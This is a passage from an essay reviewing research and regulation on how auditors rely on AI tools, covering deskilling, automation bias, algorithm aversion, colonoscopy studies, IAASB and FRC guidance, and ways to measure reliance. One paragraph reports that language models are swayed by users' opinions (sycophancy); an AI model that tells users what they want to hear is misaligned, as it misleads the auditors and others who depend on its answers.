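Familiarity could also make auditors better at using a tool. In a 2021 study by Filiz and colleagues, people predicted whether share prices would rise or fall with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Over repeated trials, they learned that the algorithm predicted better than they did and quickly adopted it. But people can learn this only if they find out which predictions were right, and auditors rarely get such clear feedback on an estimate.

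Auditors can lose skill without becoming biased. An auditor who forgets how to value a warehouse may make larger errors, both too high and too low. The lost skill leads to automation bias if the auditor accepts a tool's wrong valuation because they can no longer tell that it is wrong.

### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had all but abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory and adds to it.

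The theory begins with four conditions that affect how much people rely on a system. Among people with little or moderate experience, the least experienced rely on it most. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, they know the system well, and its reasoning seems to match an expert's. This fits the loan loss experiment, in which experienced auditors discounted the AI's evidence. The task was complex, but hardly any of them had used AI on an audit. Hampton tested all four conditions together in 2005 and found strong support for all but familiarity, which the experiment couldn't test because every participant claimed to know the system well.

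According to the theory, relying on a system can improve an expert's decisions but is risky for a novice, who lacks the knowledge to enter the right information and judge whether the answer makes sense. For example, a junior who records a half-empty warehouse as fully let will get a precise valuation that is far too high. An experienced valuer would probably notice the error, but the junior may not.

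Sutton and colleagues cite two studies that support this distinction. In a 2004 study of insolvency professionals, an expert system made novices' decisions more biased and experts' decisions less biased. In a 2011 study by Seow, novices looked for weaknesses in a company's controls. Those who had to work through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses not on the list than those who could record whatever they found. These errors of omission came from the system's design as well as the users' inexperience.

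The theory predicts that long-term use leads to "deskilling", in which experts lose skills they no longer practise and novices never acquire them. As experts' skills fade, they become more like novices and rely on the system more, which could weaken their skills further. Arnold and Sutton also predicted that a profession's knowledge would stop growing if its members used such systems widely for long enough, although Sutton and colleagues concede that this is hard to test.

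In one example, a corporate finance department installed a system to do much of its tax planning. When the company dropped the system a few years later, the staff who had once done the work could no longer do it competently. This is good evidence that people forget how to do work they have stopped doing. But the staff might have forgotten just as much if the company had sent the work to an outside adviser, so the example doesn't show that the technology itself did any special harm.

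A 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues is more informative about novices, because everyone was learning the same material. Some used a computer system that gave them easy access to information, and others searched printed sources. The computer group did better while they had the system. Several weeks later, when neither group could consult anything, the computer group remembered significantly less and performed worse.

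The evidence from auditing is too weak to support Sutton and colleagues' claim that deskilling "invariably occurs" with prolonged use in professional work.

### What long-term users know

The most relevant study of auditors is *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008). Audit support systems are software that guides a team through an audit, and some give much more help with decisions than others. Dowling and colleagues asked auditors from three major international firms to list, without using their firm's system, the main business risks of clients in an industry they knew. Auditors who normally used a system that gave little decision support listed more relevant risks than those whose system gave more.

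Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) report in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* that the auditors in Dowling and colleagues' study had about six years' experience on average, so the study is far more relevant to long use than a session with an unfamiliar tool. But Dowling and colleagues compared people at different firms and did not follow the same people over time. The firms may also have differed in their hiring, training and clients, and with only three firms, it is very hard to separate the effect of the software from other differences. Dowling and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, although Arnold and colleagues describe it as a "pattern of deskilling".

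Arnold and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Stuart and Prawitt, which compared auditors from a firm with highly formalised procedures with auditors from a firm that left more to individual judgement. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formalised firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. Strict procedures may have given them less practice at hard judgements, or the other firm may have hired abler people and the simple tasks were too easy to reveal the difference.

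Neither study measured bias. An auditor who lists fewer risks from memory may know less, or may have sensibly left the list to the software. Remembering fewer risks may matter little if the software is always available and its list is complete. To find out whether long use increases automation bias, researchers would have to give long-term users a list with an important risk missing and see whether they noticed.

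A system's design may affect how much its users learn. Arnold and colleagues tested this on 67 novice accountants, who each used a decision system to work through six re-enacted client cases during a three-day training course. Some saw screens that grouped information the way experts do, while others saw a generic layout. Some also received explanations automatically, while others had to ask for them. Expert-style screens and automatic explanations each helped novices organise their knowledge more like experts.

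Arnold and colleagues conclude that better design can counteract some deskilling. In their experiment, novices learned more from some designs than from others. But because every participant used some version of the system, the experiment can't show whether novices learn as much from the best design as they would from doing the work by hand.

### What auditors say about their skills

Interviews can cover years of experience, but they record what people believe about their skills. In *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, Dowling and Leech (2014) analysed internal documents and interviewed auditors to study a new support system that a Big Four firm had built in response to stricter regulation. The system guided teams to comply with the firm's methods and auditing standards. The auditors viewed it positively and said it helped them deliver effective audits.

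According to Sutton and colleagues, the novices at this firm thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the system made tasks easy. More experienced colleagues doubted that the novices could manage without it. Sutton and colleagues take this as a sign that novices overrate their knowledge. That may be right, but nobody tested the novices without the system, and older professionals may doubt younger ones regardless of the tools they use.

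Other interviews suggest the opposite about novices' confidence. In a 2020 study by Stensjö, junior auditors admitted that they didn't really understand what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. They seem to have been fairly aware of their own ignorance. This may be less dangerous than false confidence, because auditors who know they don't understand a test can ask somebody.

In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic applied the theory to AI by interviewing 14 people, including seven audit partners. The interviewees generally thought that firms could control the risks by limiting AI to narrow tasks, making its use optional, training staff and keeping people in charge of decisions. One partner said it would do no harm if the skills juniors need for repetitive tasks became obsolete, because juniors were learning so many technical skills instead.

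The same partner also said that if firms give AI the routine work, auditors lose the experience they need to review it, but if firms give AI the work that involves more judgement, auditors lose experience of that instead. Several interviewees worried that juniors would lose interest in mundane tasks and become complacent.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that they did not explicitly observe any loss of competence. Their interviewees were also poorly placed to report one. The theory predicts the greatest harm to juniors, but only one interviewee was an auditor below the rank of manager, and partners have a commercial reason to sound confident about their firm's tools. The reassurance also depended on firms using AI cautiously. KPMG's plan to take people out of routine testing altogether would remove some of the practice that the interviewees wanted to preserve.

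### Whether automation reduces motivation

Auditors could keep all their skills and still judge badly because they have stopped trying. Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments to test whether generative AI has this effect. They expect AI to reduce auditors' motivation because it makes decisions for them, doesn't show how it reached those decisions and replaces conversations with colleagues. They base this prediction on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation.

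The first experiment would measure auditors' motivation after a loan loss task done with or without AI. It would also test their reasoning, to see whether those who had used AI thought less carefully afterwards. The second experiment would add a possible remedy. Before the second task, which auditors do without AI, half of them would rank reasons for finding audit work rewarding, and the others would rank something irrelevant. If AI harms judgement by reducing motivation, ranking those reasons should most help the auditors who had just used AI.

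Neither experiment's results appear to have been published, so the proposal shows only what Holmstrom and Peters expect. Peters's earlier study found no sign that lower scepticism towards a tool's work carried over into later tasks. *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* also gives some reason to doubt that long use weakens auditors' judgement, since students who shared work with a tool did better than those who shared it with a colleague.

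A strength of the design is that the second task involves no AI, so auditors who judge it badly can't be following wrong output. The design also keeps the time spent on the loan task the same for everyone, so auditors who finish a loan quickly move on to another. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes one of AI's main attractions. Firms say automation frees auditors for more interesting work, whereas these auditors would use any time they saved to process more loans.

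Holmstrom and Peters planned to have 30 auditors in each group. With groups that size, their second experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting harm among auditors who received no reminder only if the harm was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. That would be a large effect for one short task in a session of 30 to 45 minutes, so the experiment could easily miss a small loss of motivation that builds up over years. They also warn that any effect might fade as auditors get used to AI.

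### Doctors with the AI switched off

Medicine allows a more direct comparison, because doctors sometimes do the same procedure with and without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

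Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined with the AI off, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned the job before AI was introduced.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. Patients in the later period were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Heavier workload is harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with or without AI, compared with 795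 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Their own performance may have fallen so far that the AI made up only part of the loss. Or something else, such as the heavier workload, may have reduced detection throughout the later period.

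Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. This explanation is closer to the loss of motivation that Holmstrom and Peters predict than to forgetting how to do the job.

A later Norwegian trial supports the idea that any harm may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors also showed no significant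 change. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and the less experienced doctors may have been improving anyway as they gained practice.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If this explains the different results, people may be most at risk when they switch between working with AI and working without it. Auditors could face the same problem if, for example, their firm's tool reads contracts only in English but a client's Polish subsidiary has contracts in Polish. An auditor who is used to the tool flagging unusual terms would then have to find them unaided.

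## Whether rules, warnings and interface design correct reliance

Regulators and standard setters have responded to AI mostly by warning auditors not to trust it too much and by applying existing duties to new tools. They have written few binding rules about reliance, and almost nothing about auditors who give too little weight to sound output.

### What the standards and codes ask

ISA 220, the international standard on managing the quality of an individual audit, makes the partner in charge responsible for that quality. The standard, reproduced in the Philippine Professional Regulation Commission's *ISA 220 (Revised)*, lists six biases that can weaken auditors' scepticism. They include anchoring, confirmation bias, overconfidence and automation bias, defined as "a tendency to favor output generated from automated systems" even when there is reason to doubt it. This definition fits an auditor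 who accepts a tool's wrong valuation better than one who misses a problem because the tool raised no alert.

The list is in the part of the standard that explains the requirements without adding to them. It suggests that partners warn their teams about judgements where bias is likely, bring in more experienced staff or review difficult areas in more depth, but does not require it. ISA 220 (Revised) also says that technology can help auditors challenge management's claims. It does not discuss auditors who ignore a tool that gives them grounds for a challenge, although some of them would be showing confirmation bias.

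The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives more practical advice, all of it about over-reliance. In one example, an auditor checks the value of a client's timber stock. The client's system shows much higher costs than last year, but the auditor remembers hearing that timber prices have fallen. The auditor accepts the system's figure because the client built the system to track such costs. The IAASB suggests that firms approve tools centrally, train staff to recognise automation bias and run campaigns in which auditors commit to audit quality. The only behavioural research the document cites is a 2012 study about getting patients to keep medical appointments.

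The IAASB's most useful suggestion concerns software design. A tool that calculates materiality, the size of error that would matter to readers of the accounts, may fill in a standard percentage and ask for an explanation only if the auditor changes it. This makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, as did Grant Thornton's rule for sample sizes, which required a memo only for disagreement. The IAASB suggests asking auditors to explain why the standard percentage is appropriate. Requiring a reason either way removes the incentive to agree, though auditors may soon learn to enter a stock sentence.

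The IAASB also argued that technology might reduce confirmation bias and groupthink, because software has no beliefs and no wish to conform. That was more plausible for the rule-based tools of 2021 than it is for language models. Seo and colleagues found that users' opinions swayed all the models they tested to some degree. The AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) warns accountants about this tendency, called sycophancy. In a poll at an AICPA conference, research into audit and accounting questions was by a wide margin the most common use of AI.

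The ethics code of the IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, comes closer to addressing both errors. Its technology revisions took effect in December 2024 (IESBA, 2026). New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, explains that practitioners must now assess whether a tool suits its purpose, understand its limitations, evaluate its data and determine "the appropriate extent of reliance". Dismissing a sound estimate breaches that duty as much as accepting a bad one. But automation bias is the only bias about reliance named in the code, and the instruction to rely on a tool appropriately doesn't give auditors a way to know when the tool is right.

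In July 2026 the IESBA followed the revisions with guidance on emerging technologies, the first in a planned series. Accountants remain fully accountable for work they produce with these technologies, according to acts.co.za's *IESBA Issues Ethical Guidance on Emerging Technologies for Accountants* (2026).

### What regulators have added

US regulators have mainly given speeches. In a December 2025 speech, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*, George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, acknowledged that AI could reduce the risk of missing irregularities by analysing entire populations of data, but warned that dependence on it could erode auditors' judgement and scepticism. The speech gave Botic's own views and created no new duties.

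Botic's speech also relied on indirect evidence. It cited an MIT study of people writing essays with a language model, and Campbell and colleagues' survey about evidence from clients' blockchains. Another speech, the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, cited research on university students. None of these studies had auditors judge an AI's work.

Botic's general advice may be more useful than the warning. Botic urged firms to back staff who raise concerns and to give them more time, even if that delays the audit report. An auditor whose tool has contradicted the client needs both support and time, so this advice could reduce under-reliance, although the speech did not present it that way. A binding PCAOB standard, QC 1000, will also require firms to design quality controls around their own risks. At the time of the speech, it was due to take effect on 15 December 2026.

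Britain's FRC issued far more detailed guidance, on generative and agentic AI, in March 2026. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. It is written for the technical teams that build the tools. The FRC suggests training staff to avoid automation bias and telling them about a tool's known faults, such as sounding confident when it is wrong.

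It also describes how auditors can misuse output that is correct. In one example, an AI tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant passages. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract, so never looks for other obligations that might belong in the accounts. Training people to spot wrong answers wouldn't help, because the tool's summary of the lease passages is correct.

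The FRC lets firms decide how much human review each tool needs. In its example of a tool that selects risky sales contracts, auditors check whether the overall result fits what they know about the client and watch for signs of a wider fault, but they do not have to check how the tool classified each contract. The firm therefore depends heavily on its earlier testing of the tool.

The FRC's guidance comes closest to addressing under-reliance when it discusses whether a firm should use a tool. Suppose a team that tests a sample of contracts would miss 30% of those with revenue errors, while a tool that reads every contract would miss 10%. By the FRC's reasoning, the firm may be right to use the tool even though some of its output will be wrong, because the audit as a whole is less likely to miss a material error. But this advice is for firms, and an individual auditor may still discount what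 the tool finds.

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid that the AICPA issued in October 2026. Under the aid, partners should understand the AI tools used on their audits, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion. As Bacudo describes it, the aid covers the risks of using AI but not the risk of ignoring it.

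More guidance is coming slowly. The IAASB consulted 243 people at eight roundtables in late 2025. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants considered human oversight "non-negotiable" and wanted safeguards against "inappropriate reliance", a phrase that could cover both errors. The board chose to write guidance rather than new quality management requirements because guidance is faster to write and easier to update. Its guide on how audit teams should use and oversee AI is due in April or May 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. The board has also proposed changes to three standards on audit evidence and responses to risk.

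### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to issue, which is probably why so many official documents recommend them. The evidence that they work is mixed. George and colleagues had a program display warnings about anchoring, but the bias persisted.

In 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested training about automation bias on people who monitored simulated flights, alone or in pairs. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because people who have learned to doubt a computer's instructions can check each one as it appears, but a missing alert gives them nothing to check. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error, which casts doubt on the idea that a second auditor will catch what the first one missed.

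Seeing a tool fail may reduce overreliance more than being told that it can fail. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people learned to control a simulated industrial process with help from an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked more of the information behind its recommendations, but the training did not eliminate overreliance. An audit firm could copy this method by planting errors in practice files, which would show auditors more mistakes in an afternoon than a very accurate tool might in several years.

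People who see an algorithm make mistakes may stop using it, as Dietvorst and colleagues found. If half the answers in a training exercise are wrong, auditors may think the tool is far worse than it is. Firms should at least tell them the real error rate and include some cases in which the tool is right and the client is wrong.

### Explanations that make checking easier

The XRB says that relying on unexplained output is unacceptable. The FRC suggests that a tool could show the chain of reasoning behind its answer and cite the information it used. Both ideas assume that auditors who see an explanation will be better at recognising a bad answer.

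Experiments outside auditing give reasons to doubt that explaining an AI's answers corrects people's reliance on it. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, perhaps simply because an explanation looks like a reason.

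In five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions, depending on how hard the maze and the explanation were. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation is unlikely to help if it is as hard to follow as the original problem. People have more reason to check when the explanation lets them spot an error quickly.

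This is a reason to give auditors precise references rather than long accounts of a model's reasoning. *The Price of Agreement* found that such accounts may also omit a user's preference that swayed the answer. If each statement in a contract summary linked to the clause it came from, and checking a summary took two minutes instead of 20, finding an error in the earlier example would take less than seven hours instead of 67. The links would mainly expose false statements, though, because a clause that the summary left out would have no link.

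The two audit experiments on explanations, one by Commerford and Holman and one by Watson, don't settle whether explanations correct reliance, because neither tested whether an explanation helped people to reject a wrong estimate.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to make people think before the AI can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's recommendation, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. The researchers called these designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer quickly.

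The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to those who don't. A firm that chooses software by staff preference might therefore reject the design that most reduces over-reliance.

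The FRC includes a version of this method in its advice on review. Someone reviewing an AI's list of risks could first write their own list and then compare the two. This should help with errors of omission, which the flight training failed to reduce, because the reviewer's list may include risks the AI missed. Writing a list first resembles Kinney and Uecker's advice to form an expectation before looking at the client's figure.

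In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This looks more like people becoming attached to their first answer than like better judgement. Recording an answer first didn't make the task take longer, so the method may take less time than firms fear.

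The study was small and its participants weren't auditors. Still, it fits the finding that people who rated companies' creditworthiness stayed anchored to their first estimates even when an AI disagreed. An auditor who has already accepted management's loan loss allowance in writing may find it harder to move to the AI's higher figure. A safer approach would be for the auditor to list which facts would change the estimate, and by how much, without committing to a number. No published study appears to have tested this with auditors.

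Auditors also can't decide first when the tool determines what they see. For example, they can't form a view on 100,000 transactions before software picks out 50 of them. The firm could instead give auditors a small random sample of the transactions the software did not flag, which would show them some of what it misses.

### Remedies tested on auditors

Most of the measures that official bodies recommend have not been tested on auditors. Researchers have tested four others, each aimed at a particular error.

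| Remedy | Bias it targets | Evidence | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting auditors to argue against what they are told | Automation bias | One experiment, by Peters: automation reduced scepticism less | Auditors doubt sound output |
| Having auditors write about their strengths | Algorithm aversion | Two experiments, by Peecher and colleagues: auditors gave AI-based advice more weight, but the advice was always sound | Auditors accept bad advice |
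| A memo about a colleague's work on a test | Weak response to warnings from inherited tests | One experiment, by Li and colleagues: 47% pursued or reported the warning, against 21% without the memo, but there was no clear effect on testing | Auditors pursue more false alarms |
| Letting auditors give input to the AI | Algorithm aversion | One experiment with 169 auditors, by Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues; the evidence that influence increases reliance comes from outside auditing | A client's optimistic assumptions enter the estimate |

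None of these experiments appears to have compared how auditors respond to correct and incorrect output. That matters because a remedy can change how much auditors rely on a tool without improving their ability to judge its output.

In the earlier loan loss allowance example, the auditor's estimate is £46 million and the tool's is £52 million. Suppose that in disagreements like this the tool is right 80% of the time and the auditor is right the other 20%. An auditor who always moves 70% of the way to the tool's figure will be wrong by £1.8 million when the tool is right and by £4.2 million when it is wrong, or about £2.3 million on average.

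After a warning about automation bias, the auditor moves only halfway. The error when the tool is wrong falls to £3 million, so the warning would look successful in a study that used only wrong output. But the error when the tool is right rises to £3 million, and the average error rises from £2.3 million to £3 million. If the tool were right only 20% of the time, the same warning would reduce the average error from £3.7 million to £3 million.

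A better remedy would help the auditor tell when the tool is right and when it is wrong. If the auditor moved 80% of the way towards the tool's estimate when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, the average error would fall to about £1.3 million. To do this, the auditor needs information about the particular estimate, such as the date of the property valuations behind it, which a general reminder to be sceptical doesn't provide.

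The official emphasis on over-reliance could therefore do harm when a tool contradicts the client. An auditor who wants to avoid an argument with the finance director can cite the risk of automation bias as a reason to disregard the tool's estimate. The same warning may help the auditor when the tool agrees with the client.

Firms could use different prompts depending on whether a tool finds nothing wrong or produces an estimate that contradicts management's. In the first case, the software could prompt auditors to state what evidence would show that the tool had missed something. In the second, it could require them to give a specific reason for rejecting the tool's estimate, along with the evidence for management's figure. This extends the IAASB's suggestion that auditors should have to justify accepting a tool's answer as well as changing it. A second prompt would mean more writing for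 auditors who may already be tired, so firms should first test whether the prompts lead them to write anything they would not have written anyway.

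## How a change in bias could be measured

An audit firm that introduces an AI tool might want to know how much its auditors rely on it, whether their answers have become more accurate, and whether an existing bias such as anchoring has weakened. It needs to measure each separately, because auditors can rely heavily on the tool and anchor less on the client's figure but still make bigger mistakes than before.

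### Reliance, accuracy and bias

For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which Ulla and Commerford also used:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology experts, leaves these cases out and gives an average weight of 0.51. Such cases could matter a lot in an audit, because advice that matches an auditor's mistaken estimate may stop the auditor from looking further.

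*Stuck on Suggestions* treats an auditor's shift toward the AI's estimate as a sign of anchoring on the AI. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions that label. An auditor who moves halfway to a sound estimate may have learned something from it, so giving the AI's estimate a high weight is not in itself a bias.

The formula also requires a first estimate that the auditor made before seeing the advice. Recording one also lets researchers work out how accurate the person could have been by making the best use of both the estimate and the advice, according to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). But people who record an answer may become attached to it, as the veterinary radiologists seemed to. An experiment should therefore include some auditors who see the tool's output without recording a first estimate, to check whether recording one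 changes the final answer.

Accuracy is the distance between the final estimate and what the evidence supports. For complex estimates the evidence often supports a range, so *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* proposes that an expert panel set a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The error in an estimate x is then:

error = the largest of L − x, 0 and x − U

The size of an anchoring bias is the gap between the average estimates of auditors who saw a high figure from the client and those who saw a low one. Measuring that gap with and without the tool gives the change:

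change in bias = (high-anchor mean − low-anchor mean with the tool) − (high-anchor mean − low-anchor mean without it)

A negative result means anchoring has fallen. For Tidwell's property appraisers, the formula gives $12,000 − $15,500, or −$3,500 an acre, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the database had helped. The same formula can measure a halo effect if the groups receive a flattering or an unflattering briefing, and order effects if they read the evidence in opposite orders.

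A firm can measure the weight of advice and the change in bias even for an estimate whose true value nobody will ever learn. Measuring accuracy, however, requires knowing the true value.

### Less anchoring but a bigger error

Suppose the evidence supports valuing a building at £50 million, but the client values it at £60 million. Without a tool, the auditor puts a weight of 0.5 on the client's £10 million excess and arrives at £55 million. With a tool, the auditor reduces the weight on the client's excess to 0.3 and puts a weight of 0.4 on any error in the tool's figure.

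If the tool gives the correct figure of £50 million, the auditor answers 50 + 0.3 × 10 = £53 million. If it gives £62 million, the auditor answers 50 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = £57.8 million. We can find the anchoring gap by repeating the calculation with a client who says £40 million. The results in the table are in millions of pounds, except for the weight of advice.

| Tool | Answer when the client says 60 | Weight of advice | Gap between high and low anchors | Error when the client says 60 |
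|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55 | – | 10 | 5 |
| Right (says 50) | 53 | 0.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong (says 62) | 57.8 | 0.4 | 6 | 7.8 |

The auditor's reliance on the tool and the fall in anchoring are the same whether the tool is right or wrong, but the auditor's error falls if the tool is right and rises if it is wrong. If the tool is wrong a share p of the time, the average error in £ million is 3(1 − p) + 7.8p, or 3 + 4.8p. This exceeds the original error of £5 million when p is above about 42%.

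A usable audit tool would be wrong far less often, so by this measure it is worth having. But suppose only an error above £6 million would matter to readers of the accounts. An auditor without the tool never makes an error that large, but an auditor who uses it makes one whenever the tool is wrong, even if that is rare.

The 42% threshold also depends on the tool being wrong in the client's favour. If it gave an estimate of £38 million instead, the two influences would partly cancel out and the auditor would answer £48.2 million, an error of £1.8 million. If the tool's errors were equally likely to be £12 million too high or too low, the average error would stay below £5 million however often it was wrong. A tool that takes management's forecasts as inputs is more likely to err in the client's favour.

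Anchoring can fall without the auditor becoming more critical of the client. An auditor who starts at £55 million and moves 40% of the way to any other number keeps 60% of the client's original influence, so anchoring falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A tool that showed everyone the same arbitrary number would reduce the gap just as much if auditors gave it the same weight. To find out whether a tool has changed how auditors treat the client's figure, researchers should compare the measured gap with the predicted one, which here is £10 million × (1 − 0.4) = £6 million. A gap clearly below £6 million would suggest a further effect.

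Measuring errors as distances from an acceptable range can hide a bias. If the panel accepted anything from £47 million to £53 million, the auditor with the right tool would have an error of zero, even though the client's figure had raised the auditor's answer by £3 million.

### Judgements with two possible answers

Auditors often have to decide whether to accept an item or investigate it, which leaves no distance to measure. Researchers can count errors instead:

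commission error rate = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

omission error rate = problems missed without a warning ÷ all problems for which the tool gave no warning

Both rates need a comparison group that had no tool. In the engine-fire study, for example, comparing the groups shows that the automated checklist added about 50 percentage points to the share of pilots who shut down the wrong engine.

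Counting how often people agree with the AI is a poor substitute. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, people who accept everything from an accurate system perform well without ever judging its output. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios that avoid this problem, because they count only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

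relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, while someone who never switches scores the reverse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often study reliance on good and bad output separately, although appropriate reliance requires people to accept good output and reject bad output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both ratios to study how an AI's systematic errors combine with people's tendency to ignore how common something is.

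Signal detection theory offers another way to separate the ability to tell good output from bad from a general willingness to accept it. Following right output counts as a hit, and following wrong output as a false alarm. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

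An auditor who follows 84% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of about −0.5, which means they lean towards accepting outputs. After a warning about automation bias, the auditor might follow 50% of the right outputs and 16% of the wrong ones. The criterion would rise to about 0.5 but the sensitivity would still be about 1, so the warning would have made the auditor more suspicious but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

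An experiment on faces shows how these measures can change the interpretation of a result. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people online whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI or people, and the guidance was wrong half the time. The attributed source made no significant difference. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Pearson and colleagues concluded that participants had used the guidance strategically.

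However, people in an earlier study had classified such faces correctly about 67% of the time without guidance. At that rate, participants who ignored the guidance would still have agreed with it on about 27 of the faces where it was right and 13 of those where it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have increased agreement by three or four faces in each case. Sensitivity was 0.90, almost the same as the 0.88 we would expect from people who ignored the guidance, but the criterion was −0.28 instead of zero.

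The negative criterion measures a tendency to agree with the guidance, because Pearson and colleagues define a hit as a correct answer with correct guidance and a false alarm as an incorrect answer with incorrect guidance. They interpret it instead as a tendency to call faces real. The comparison would be firmer if the people without guidance had taken part in the same experiment.

Asking people how much they rely on a tool is even less informative. Participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

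### The missing experiment

No published experiment with auditors appears to have measured an old bias with no tool, with a tool that was right and with a tool that was wrong. Such an experiment could use the building from the worked example. Half the auditors would see the client's figure of £60 million before giving an estimate, and the other half would not see it. Each half would be split into five groups, making ten in all. One group would get no advice, one would get a right figure from an AI, one would get a wrong figure from an AI, and the other two would get the same right or wrong figure from a human specialist.

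| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Client's figure shown or hidden, with no advice | The original anchoring bias |
| The same difference with AI advice, minus the difference without advice | The change in anchoring |
| Right AI advice or no advice | The benefit of a right tool |
| Wrong AI advice or no advice | The harm from a wrong tool |
| Identical advice from the AI or the specialist | Algorithm aversion, or a preference for the machine |

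Kahn and colleagues used a similar design in their aircraft experiment, which included some rounds without advice. But participants could not change their answers in those rounds, so the experiment did not measure how often people change their minds without advice. In an audit experiment, the group without advice should have the same time and opportunity to revise their answers as the group with advice.

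The wrong advice must contain an error that an auditor could catch by reading the file, because nobody can be blamed for missing an undetectable one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* found a realistic model for such an error in Barclays' 2024 annual report. A search for the £36 million the bank had set aside for its lowest-risk group of British mortgages led to another page that also gave £36 million. On that page, the figure was the total of a different adjustment, and only £7 million of it concerned that group. An auditor who opened the page to check would find the expected number, year and currency.

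An experiment that gives people only right advice can make a computer aid look purely helpful, which is one reason to include wrong advice too. When Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search mammograms with an aid for finding cancer, the aid reduced missed cancers when it was right, but increased both misses and false alarms when it was wrong.

### How many auditors it would take

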